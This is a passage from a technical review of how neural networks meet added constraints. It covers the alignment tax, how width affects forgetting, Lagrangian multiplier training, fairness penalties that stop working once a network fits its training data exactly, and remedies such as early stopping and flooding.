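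One experiment tested whether spare units could reduce the alignment tax by fine-tuning the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions. One run trained every weight, and another trained only the 20% of units that looked redundant. The score on GSM8K, a maths test, was 9.2% before training, 8.8% after training every weight and 13.4% after training only the spare units. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score rose from 32.2% to 37.8% after training every weight, but only to 33.7% after training the spare units. Restricting training to the spare units therefore avoided the small loss in maths but limited the gain in general knowledge.

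This is weak evidence that redundancy itself helped. Li and Kim tested only one model, trained it on general instructions instead of safety, and gave the restricted run twice as many passes through the data. Their main comparison also lacks a run that trains a random 20% of the units, which matters because Adewuyi and colleagues found that training a random 1% of a model's weights can work about as well as training them all.

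### A geometric model of the alignment tax

A wider network has more dimensions in each layer, so it might have more room for new constraints. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a formula for this effect. The formula assumes that a language model represents safety and each capability as a direction in the space of one layer's activations, which has d dimensions if the layer has d units.

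Let v be the safety direction, with length 1, and let P project onto the space spanned by the capability directions. Young defines the tax rate as

τ = ‖Pv‖².

This is the share of the safety direction's squared length that lies in directions used by capabilities. The same calculation for the three-weight model, with its old inputs in place of the capabilities, gives 2/3. If training can shift the activities by a distance of at most B, the greatest possible gain in safety that leaves every capability unchanged is

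B√(1 − τ).

When τ is 0, the whole shift can go towards safety. When τ is 2/3, the gain is at most 58% of B, and when τ is 1, no gain is possible.

Some of the overlap may exist only because the model has to fit many unrelated concepts into a limited space. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction. With m′ unrelated capabilities, the average total is m′/d. Young adds a fixed overlap τ₀, which comes from the data and does not depend on width, so that

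τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d.

| Width d | Unrelated capabilities m′ | τ with no fixed overlap | τ with a fixed overlap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 41 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 41 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 4,096 | 164 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Making the layer four times as wide cuts the tax rate from 4% to 1% when there is no fixed overlap, but only from 29% to 26% when there is a fixed overlap of 0.25. With that overlap, the same widening raises the safety gain available without reducing capabilities from 84% to 86% of B, and no width can raise it above 87%.

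As the last row of the table shows, width does not help if the number of unrelated capabilities, m′, grows in proportion to it, because m′/d then stays the same. If m′ grows more slowly, for example with the square root of the width, the incidental overlap still shrinks towards zero. Larger models can do more things that their developers want to preserve, so m′ may well grow, but Young does not estimate how fast.

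Young expects the fixed overlap to be large where a useful skill and a dangerous one are nearly the same. Persuasive writing and manipulation both require a model of the reader's beliefs, and knowledge of chemistry can help someone make a medicine or a poison. For arithmetic and translation, Young expects mostly incidental overlap, which should shrink with width. Measuring the overlap for each task in models of different widths could test this, but Young reports no such experiment.

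The theory also fits some earlier results, although Young accepts that many other theories would fit them too. Young cites a 2025 finding by Huang and colleagues that safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities, and suggests that reasoning shares more of the model's internals with the decision to comply with a request. Young also cites losses of up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding from Niu and colleagues, and suggests that large overlaps could explain them. Niu and colleagues mention losses of that size but do not connect them to a particular test, and their detailed scores show much smaller losses on mathematics and coding.

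A more basic problem is that the squared overlap is the same whether a shift helps or harms the capability. If the safety and capability directions are 60 degrees apart, a shift of length 1 towards safety raises the capability by 0.5. If they are 120 degrees apart, the same shift lowers it by 0.5. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases. Young acknowledges that improving a capability can sometimes help safety, but still predicts that capability losses will be proportional to the squared overlap, although a signed overlap would predict them better.

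The squared version correctly measures the room left when training must keep capabilities exactly as they are, because improvements are then forbidden as well as losses. For the same reason, projection can block a change that would have helped both safety and capability.

Young also argues that preserving a capability can make two safety goals easier to reconcile. Suppose the two goals are perpendicular, and a capability direction has an inner product of 0.6 with one and −0.6 with the other. Holding the capability fixed leaves only part of each goal available, and these parts have a cosine of 0.56 instead of 0, so the goals seem to agree more. But the cosine rescales each remaining part to full length. Without rescaling, a shift of length 1 can advance both goals equally by at most 0.71, with or without the constraint. Adding a constraint can never improve the best achievable result, though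 it might steer an imperfect training method away from a bad choice.

Young's other assumptions limit the theory to small changes and average behaviour. Larger changes could rotate the safety and capability directions. An attacker can also search for inputs that the average direction represents poorly, so Young expects robust safety to reduce capability more than the formula predicts. Real models do not arrange their concepts at random, so the exact rate m′/d is less certain than the general distinction between incidental and fixed overlap.

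### Size, width and training data

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compares truthfulness and reasoning in 63 language models from 16 families. The preprint measures reasoning with HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible continuation of a short passage, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For each step up in model size within a family, Amin divides the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. A negative result means the larger model is better at one test and worse at the other.

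In most families, the two scores moved in opposite directions among small models and in the same direction among larger ones. The size at which this changed ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in the Falcon family. The Phi and Qwen3 families showed no conflict at any tested size, which Amin attributes to carefully selected training data. If that is right, parameter count alone does not determine how well a model can meet two demands at once.

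These results come from base models of different sizes, so they do not measure what a given model loses through safety training. The turning points are also uncertain. For Pythia, the family with the most detailed analysis, the estimate is 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so the data are compatible with no reversal in that family.

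Amin's main evidence about width comes from dividing both test scores by model width. In all five families tested, this turned a negative correlation into a strongly positive one. However, as Amin acknowledges, such a division can create a positive correlation by itself. Suppose three models have widths of 1, 2 and 4, HellaSwag scores of 30, 40 and 50, and TruthfulQA scores of 25, 24 and 23. The original scores move in opposite directions. After division, they are 30, 20 and 12.5 on HellaSwag and 25, 12 and 5.75 on TruthfulQA, so they fall together.

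In a separate experiment on the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, Amin compared the model's average activity on reasoning prompts with its average activity on truthfulness prompts. The similarity fell from 0.725 in the hidden layers to 0.639 after the final step, which turns activity into word predictions. Replacing that step with a wider one raised the similarity to 0.805. This suggests that the output step can be a bottleneck. But similar activity does not necessarily mean better answers, so the result does not show that a wider model would be both more truthful and better at reasoning.

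The evidence about training data also has gaps. On a similar internal measure, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.025 and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion scored 0.830. The models are close in size, so something else must explain most of the difference. Amin credits the choice of training data but concedes other parts of training also changed between the two generations.

### Width and forgetting

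Experiments on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, test the effect of width more directly. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when the network loses most of its ability on earlier tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on five versions of the MNIST digits, rotated by 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees. They trained on each version for five passes through the data and did not return to it. The table gives the results in per cent. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

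| Units per layer | Average forgetting | Final accuracy, tasks in sequence | Accuracy, all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36.9 | 65.9 | 91.2 |
| 128 | 31.5 | 70.8 | 93.4 |
| 512 | 29.6 | 72.6 | 94.1 |
| 2,048 | 26.7 | 75.2 | 94.0 |

Making the layers 64 times as wide reduced forgetting by a little more than a quarter, with the first fourfold increase helping the most. The wide networks were also slightly more accurate on each task just after training on it, so they did not forget less because they had learned less.

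The last column shows that even the narrowest network handled all five tasks with 91.2% accuracy when it trained on them together. Training can find good settings for all the tasks at that width, so most of the forgetting happens because learning the tasks in sequence doesn't reach those settings, not because the tasks are incompatible. Even the widest network, trained in sequence, did worse than the narrowest one trained on all the tasks at once.

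The pattern was similar when Mirzadeh and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each. Forgetting averaged 29.4 points in a convolutional network eight times the usual width, compared with 37.3 at the usual width.

Adding parameters through depth did not have this benefit. On the 20-task problem, a network with 10 layers and 3.72 million parameters forgot 29.4 points, while one with 28 narrower layers and 3.58 million parameters forgot 36.2. The number of parameters alone therefore does not predict how well a network keeps what it has learned. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that deeper networks receive larger gradients in their early layers, which push them further from their earlier solutions.

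The way a network computes a function can matter even when its capacity stays the same. Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 1 on (1, 0), with weights (1, 0). Learning to output 1 on (0, 1) changes only w₂, so the old output is safe. Now write the same function as

a(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂),

and start from a = 1, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. Gradient descent on the new example changes u₂ and also the shared weight a. With very small steps, it ends with a at about 1.27 and u₂ at about 0.79, and the output on the old example rises from 1 to 1.27. Both models can represent the same functions, but only the one with a shared weight forgets. Mirzadeh and colleagues use a two-layer linear network to make the same point.

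They give three reasons why width might reduce forgetting. In their wider networks, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular, fewer weights had large gradients, and the weights stayed closer to the solution for the first task. Staying close should limit forgetting because the old loss can rise by no more than the distance the weights move multiplied by the steepest slope of that loss nearby. The measurements are correlational, so they do not show how much each factor contributes.

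Other experiments found less benefit from width. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) trained three kinds of image classifier at different widths on one group of CIFAR-10 classes and then on another. Wider networks were more accurate on each task but forgot about as much as narrower ones. These networks trained for 30 passes over each task's data, enough to fit every training image, while those of Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for only five.

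Training length may explain some of the disagreement. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that training to high accuracy increased average forgetting, because the networks reached a higher peak accuracy on each task and so could lose more of it. The experiments also used different tasks and networks, so this explanation is tentative.

The 2023 work also tested whether wide networks forget less because their features barely change, as they would under the constant-kernel theory. It measured how far the weights of increasingly wide networks moved during training on a sequence of tasks. The relative change stayed large even at widths beyond those in practical use. This is consistent with the finding that wider networks move less, because a smaller movement can still be far too large for the theory to apply. The result suggests that the theory's guarantees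 against forgetting do not cover networks of ordinary width.

Widening a network to protect old behaviour also takes a lot of time and energy, so Mirzadeh and colleagues advise against using width as the main remedy. In their experiments, a 32-unit network that kept between 125 and 250 old examples and continued to train on them did about as well as much wider networks that kept none. Combining width with stored examples worked best.

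## Constraints met in training and broken on new data

Training on old and new examples together prevents much of the damage that later constraints do to earlier ones, but it checks each constraint only on those examples. The added constraints, like accuracy, therefore have to generalise to new data. Large networks pose a particular difficulty because they can satisfy a constraint by fitting every training example exactly, without the constraint having its intended effect.

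### Multipliers that grow while a constraint is broken

Ramirez and colleagues showed that a penalty with a fixed coefficient can miss the solution. The main alternative adjusts the coefficients, called multipliers, during training. It starts from the Lagrangian, which adds the constraints to the loss:

ℓ₀ + λ₁ℓ₁ + λ₂ℓ₂ + … + λₘℓₘ.

Here ℓ₀ is the ordinary loss, ℓᵢ is the amount by which the network exceeds the i-th limit, and λᵢ is that limit's multiplier. If ℓᵢ is negative, the network is within the limit. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, describe the usual procedure:

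1. Set every multiplier to zero.
2. Keep the multipliers fixed and train the network to minimise the Lagrangian.
3. Change each multiplier to max(0, λᵢ + ηℓᵢ), where η is a step size. It grows while the network breaks the constraint and shrinks, but never below zero, while there is room to spare.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose the loss is (w − 3)² and w must not exceed 1. For a given multiplier λ, the Lagrangian (w − 3)² + λ(w − 1) is lowest at w = 3 − λ/2. With a step size of 1, λ rises from 0 to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, while w falls from 3 to 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. They approach the solution, λ = 4 and w = 1.

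The final multiplier also measures how fast the best loss falls as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best loss from 4 to 3.61. This drop of 0.39 is close to the multiplier times the change in the limit, 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

### Constraints that take turns failing

With neural networks, this procedure may never settle. Suppose training can produce only two networks. Network A has a loss of 0 but exceeds the limit by 1, and network B has a loss of 2 but stays below the limit by 1. The Lagrangian is λ for A and 2 − λ for B, so training produces A when the multiplier λ is below 1 and B when it is above 1. With a step size of 0.3, λ climbs to 1.2 and training produces B. λ then drops to 0.9, training produces A again, and the cycle repeats. The two networks meet the limit on average, but a developer who stops at an arbitrary moment may end up with A.

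A richer class of networks can end the cycle. Suppose the class also contains network C, which meets the limit exactly and has a loss of 0.5. C's Lagrangian is 0.5 for any value of the multiplier λ. Once λ reaches 0.6, training produces C, and λ stops changing because C's violation is zero.

Elenter and colleagues observed such swings in a run with several fairness constraints. After accuracy had settled, the network broke each constraint, with one exception, in 30% to 45% of the iterations, and it broke at least one in 85% of them. If a network breaks each of four constraints 38% of the time, independently, it breaks at least one of them 85% of the time. To avoid this problem, earlier guarantees relied on storing many networks from the run and choosing one at random for each prediction, which is impractical and makes decisions harder to explain.

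Their theorem shows that a rich enough class makes this random choice unnecessary. Let ν be the greatest distance between any function in an idealised class and the nearest function that the network can compute. Once the multipliers reach their best values, every network that minimises the Lagrangian has constraint values within a constant times √ν of those of the ideal solution. Making ν 100 times smaller therefore makes the bound ten times smaller. The constant is larger when there are more constraints or when they are harder to meet.

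The experiment used COMPAS, a set of criminal records that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. The constraints limited how much changing the gender or race in a record could change the prediction. The last network from training satisfied the constraints about as well as a random choice among the stored networks, and both were slightly less accurate than a network trained without constraints. A richer model reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. However, the experiment varied richness by compressing the input data, so the less rich models also had less information to work with.

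The theorem assumes that step 2 comes close to the minimum. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) proves that a version of gradient descent can reach a nearly optimal solution that nearly satisfies the constraints if a two-layer ReLU network is wide enough. The proof keeps the weights close to their starting values and relies on the network behaving almost like a linear model, so it has the same limits as the constant-kernel theory of training.

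### What finite data adds to the bound

Elenter and colleagues leave out the error that comes from training on a finite sample. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020), in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*, include it. They compare the lowest loss that any function can achieve under the constraints with the value that the multiplier method calculates from N examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

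(1 + Λ)Mε + 2B√([1 + ln(4(2N)ᵈ/δ)]/N).

The first term comes from using a limited class of networks. The class can approximate any function with an average error of ε, M is the fastest rate at which the losses change with the output, and Λ is the sum of the best multipliers. Hard constraints have large multipliers, so they increase the effect of a poor approximation.

The second term accounts for the finite amount of data. B is the largest possible loss, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels.

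A larger class usually reduces ε and increases d. Suppose M = B = 1, Λ = 4, δ = 0.05, and there are a million examples. If a larger class reduces ε from 0.01 to 0.001 and raises d from 100 to 1,000, the first term falls from 0.05 to 0.005 but the second rises from 0.08 to 0.24, so the guarantee gets worse overall.

The bound guarantees nothing for a network that can fit any labels on its training examples. The network's d is at least N, so with a million examples the second term is above 7, although no loss can exceed 1. The constraints may still hold on new data, but a count of everything the class could fit can't show that they will. A useful guarantee for such a network must account for which solution training selects.

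Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, extend the theory to losses such as error rates. They also show that enforcing constraints exactly on a sample can rule out the best model. In a simplified version of their example, there are two candidates, with weights (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the real constraints are w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≤ 1. Both candidates satisfy them, and the first has the lower loss, 1/16 compared with 1/8. On a sample, the constraints become

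w₁ ≥ 1 + t·w₂ and w₂ ≤ 1 + t·w₁,

where t is the average of some random noise. If t is 0.01, the first candidate breaks the first constraint, because 1 is less than 1.01. If t is −0.01, it breaks the second, because 1 is more than 0.99. The average is almost never exactly zero, so the sample nearly always excludes the better model, however many examples there are. A small tolerance solves the problem here, but it can also let in models that break the real constraints.

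### An exact fit leaves the penalty nothing to correct

Suppose a network classifies all its training examples correctly, including 9,000 people from one group and 1,000 from another. The error rate is 0% in both groups, so a penalty on the difference between the two rates is zero. Increasing the penalty's coefficient has no effect, and a multiplier that grows with the violation doesn't grow. On new people, the network may still be 95% accurate for the first group and 70% accurate for the second.

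Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues studied this effect in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) using MinDiff, a fairness method in Google's TensorFlow software. MinDiff is designed for equality of opportunity, meaning that the classifier misses the same share of actual positives in each group. Its penalty compares the outputs for actual positives in the two groups and is zero when those outputs have the same distribution. They added the penalty to the loss with a fixed coefficient of 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

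One experiment trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. Only 15% of the people in the collection are blond, and 6% of those are men. Networks with a width (the number of channels in the first block) of about 11 or more could fit the training data exactly. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of blond men and blond women that the networks missed in new photographs.

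| Width | Exact fit possible | Gap without penalty | Gap with coefficient 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 7 | No | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 13 | Yes | 42.8 | 43.1 |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

The penalty clearly reduced the gap only at width 5, and even there 37 points remained. At widths 9 and 19 it had about the same small effect, within the margin of error, although only the width-19 network could fit the training data exactly. CelebA alone is therefore modest evidence that the penalty fails because the network interpolates.

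The pattern was clearer on Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Veldanda and colleagues passed the output of a fixed, pretrained network through 10 to 10,000 random ReLU units and trained only a final classifier. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between backgrounds when there were fewer than about 400 units, but had no effect well above that number.

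The course of training also supports the explanation. On CelebA, the large network's training loss and training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps, while the small network's training gap stayed positive.

Once a network fits its training data exactly, a fairness constraint on errors has no effect because there are no training errors left to constrain. A demographic parity constraint can still have an effect. As the first section showed, a network that reproduces unequal approval rates in its training labels violates demographic parity, so a penalty on that difference continues to oppose the exact fit.

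### Rare groups and memorised exceptions

A large network may fit its training data exactly by learning a shortcut and memorising the exceptions. Suppose 1,000 pictures of birds include 950 with the usual background and 50 with the wrong one. A network that relies on the background has to memorise those 50. If the bird's shape is hard to see in 80 pictures, a network that relies on shape has to memorise 80, so relying on the background is easier. But that network fails on nearly every new picture with the wrong background.

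The balance shifts towards shape if the rare group is larger or shape is a better clue. With 300 wrong backgrounds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise 300 exceptions, so using shape becomes easier. A network too small to memorise the exceptions keeps making mistakes on them, so a fairness penalty can still influence its training.

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues investigated why overparameterisation can make networks rely more on such shortcuts. According to Veldanda and colleagues, that study examined the ratio of majority to minority examples and how informative the shortcut is compared with the feature that should decide the answer. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding part of the majority group makes overparameterised models fairer. In the example above, keeping 50 pictures of each kind makes the background misleading in half of the remaining pictures, while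 shape is unclear in only about eight. The drawback is losing 900 usable pictures.

Another 2020 method from Sagawa and colleagues minimises the loss of whichever group does worst. It also stopped working when the training loss approached zero, because the model then fit every group equally well. Weight decay and early stopping restored its effect. Menon and colleagues reported in 2021 that retraining with fewer majority-group examples, or setting a separate decision threshold for each group, also made overparameterised models fairer.

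Extra width doesn't always harm rare groups. Without a fairness penalty, the CelebA gap between blond men and blond women fell from 48.8 points at width 5 to 42.5 at width 64. The harm seems to depend on the data and training method as well as size.

Rare groups also provide less evidence about whether a constraint holds. In the 2021 bound from Chamon and colleagues, each constraint has its own finite-data term. Ignoring logarithms, this term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples the constraint applies to. CelebA's training set contains roughly 1,500 blond men, or about one image in 111, so the term for a constraint on them is about ten times as large as the term for overall accuracy.

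*FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a difference of about this size in ResNet-10 networks trained on CelebA. Equalised odds requires equal accuracy across groups for each true label. The gap between training and test data was more than ten times as large for violations of equalised odds as for classification error. This measure covers several groups, so the rough agreement with the calculation for blond men could be a coincidence.

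### Robust on the training examples

Robustness can fail to carry over in much the same way. Bubeck and Sellke's law concerns how smoothly a network can fit its training data, and they called the link to robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, start from a simple inequality. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance σ², so no predictor can have an average squared error below σ² on new data. A network has a training error of e and a Lipschitz constant of L, and an attacker may move each input by a distance of up to ρ. The network's worst-case error on the training data is then at most (√e + Lρ)², so

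robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√e + Lρ)².

If the network fits its labels exactly, with σ² = 0.25, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, its robust error is at most 0.01 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data. A smoother network has a lower bound on its training error, so the guaranteed gap is larger. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since even the best predictor has an error of 0.25 on new data. A low robust error on noisy training labels is therefore poor evidence of robustness on new data.

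More and colleagues then use the gap to derive a limit on smoothness. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they get the same growth rate as Wu and colleagues. That rate hardly restricts anything at the scale of MNIST, where 60,000 to the power 1/784 is about 1.01. When they consider only functions with small errors, the limit also depends on ρ and on the number of examples.

They also prove that, for functions with the same Lipschitz limit, the robust losses are at most twice as complex as the ordinary ones, measured by how well they can match random signs. In this worst-case sense, robustness is not much harder to generalise than accuracy. But More and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found "robust overfitting", in which continued adversarial training improves robustness on the training data while reducing it on new data.

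### More solutions, more unwanted ones

The abundance of solutions can also be an argument against large models. If developers accept any model that satisfies a list of constraints, a larger class contains more models that pass, including more that behave badly in ways the list doesn't cover. On this view, the list has to grow with the class. If each constraint independently rules out 90% of the unwanted models, six constraints reduce a million of them to one on average, but reducing a trillion to one takes twelve. The number of distinguishable functions can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, as in Bubeck and Sellke's proof, so the number of constraints might have to grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

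In the earlier example with training inputs 0, 1 and 2, adding the unit v · max(0, x − 2) to a straight line left the output at x = 3 undetermined, so determining it requires another constraint.

However, having more unwanted models raises the risk only if they also become a larger share of the models that training is likely to produce. If a larger class has a thousand times as many unwanted models and a thousand times as many good ones, a random choice among those that pass is no riskier than before.

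The main reply is that training tends to select simple solutions, even though the larger class contains infinitely many unwanted functions. In the example, the added unit is off on all three training inputs, so the gradient for v is zero and training on them never changes v. If v starts close to zero, the output at x = 3 stays close to 3, and weight decay would shrink v further.

Real networks also provide some evidence for this reply. In Veldanda and colleagues' experiments, ordinary test error fell again as networks grew beyond the size needed for an exact fit. That would be surprising if training produced a random solution from a set that grew with the network.

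A preference for simple solutions helps only when the simple solution is the one developers want. In the bird example, relying on the background and memorising 50 exceptions may be simpler than learning shapes. Adding more constraints of the same kind doesn't help, because another 1,000 birds on their usual backgrounds would favour the same shortcut. Pictures of birds on unusual backgrounds would help, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer for them. A network can also satisfy a penalty on its internal signals without changing in the way developers intended.

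The argument for more constraints is therefore strongest where a shortcut is easier to learn than the intended behaviour. Elsewhere, a larger class may need few extra constraints or none. The constraints need to cover the cases where the solution that training tends to find fails, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether they do.

### Setting the multipliers on held-out data

Developers can check constraints on examples that the network has not trained on. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) uses one dataset to train the weights for given multipliers, and a separate validation set to check whether the resulting network breaks the constraints and to adjust the multipliers. Overfitting the validation set is less of a risk because only the multipliers are fitted to it, and there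 may be only a few of them, compared with millions of weights.

Cotter and colleagues' first algorithm allows only a finite grid of multiplier values, each of which leads to one network. Suppose the grid has 1,000 points and the validation set has 10,000 examples. A standard bound then gives a 95% probability that every network's validation error rate is within about 2.3 percentage points of its true rate, however many weights the networks have. The algorithm returns a random mixture of networks instead of a single one. They also report that simpler versions, which have no guarantee, satisfied constraints better on new data than training on one dataset did.

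This remedy can still fail when networks fit their training data exactly. If a network misses more people in one group of the validation set, the multiplier rises, but it applies to a penalty on the training data, where the violation is already zero. The theorem's bound on constraint violations doesn't depend on the complexity of the network class, but it holds only if losses on the training data are close enough to those on new data across the whole class. A class that can fit any labels is unlikely to meet that condition.

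Changing the decision threshold for each group avoids this problem, because it uses errors on held-out data directly. If a network misses too many blond men at a threshold of 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.3 for men identifies more of them but also labels some dark-haired men as blond. The system must then have access to each person's group when it makes a decision.

### Stopping short of an exact fit

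Another remedy keeps the training loss above zero, so that the fairness penalty still has errors to work on. Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data starts to rise. Weight decay makes it harder to fit every example. Flooding, which Veldanda and colleagues were the first to test in fair training, replaces the ordinary loss ℓ with

|ℓ − b| + b.

If b is 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.04, the new expression equals 0.16, and reducing it means raising the loss back towards 0.1.

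The next table gives Veldanda and colleagues' test errors on CelebA, in per cent. In each case, they also chose separate thresholds for men and women to keep the difference between the shares of blond men and blond women missed to at most 10 percentage points.

| Training method | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| Fairness penalty | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
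| Penalty and weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| Penalty and early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| Penalty and flooding at 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

The penalty alone didn't reduce the error at any of these widths, not even at width 5, where it had narrowed the original gap. With early stopping or flooding, the widest network did best. Overparameterisation is therefore compatible with this fairness constraint if the network isn't trained to an exact fit.

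Some of the improvement probably comes from less overfitting in general. With flooding, the widest network had an error of 4.67%, lower than the 4.99% it reached with no penalty and no limit on the gap. The comparison doesn't include a network trained with flooding or early stopping but without the penalty, so it can't separate the two effects.

However, the penalty itself seems to contribute. Raising its coefficient from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the widest network's error from 5.45% to 4.70% with early stopping, but raised it from 5.88% to 6.07% without early stopping.

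No method worked best everywhere. Flooding helped only slightly on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay did better. On CelebA, increasing weight decay to 0.1 reduced the error at width 19 but raised it to 6.57% at width 64. Smaller training batches helped only in networks barely large enough for an exact fit. Early stopping on CelebA worked much better when it was based on the ordinary validation loss, without the fairness penalty.

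Deng and colleagues subtract a margin from the score of the correct class during training, with larger margins for rare groups, so on a rare example the correct class must outscore the others by more to reach the same loss. Their theory sets the margins of two classes in inverse proportion to the fourth root of their sample sizes, adjusted for the sizes of the groups within each class. A class with one sixteenth of another's adjusted sample size gets twice the margin. They report that combining this with an existing fairness method made fairness carry over significantly better to new data on several datasets.

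It is less clear whether the effect lasts in a network that trains for very long. Such a network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores, and a margin of 2 matters when the correct score leads by 3 but hardly matters when it leads by 300. Deng and colleagues acknowledge a competing claim that the adjustment must multiply the scores, but reply that this claim is based on a different kind of example and model.
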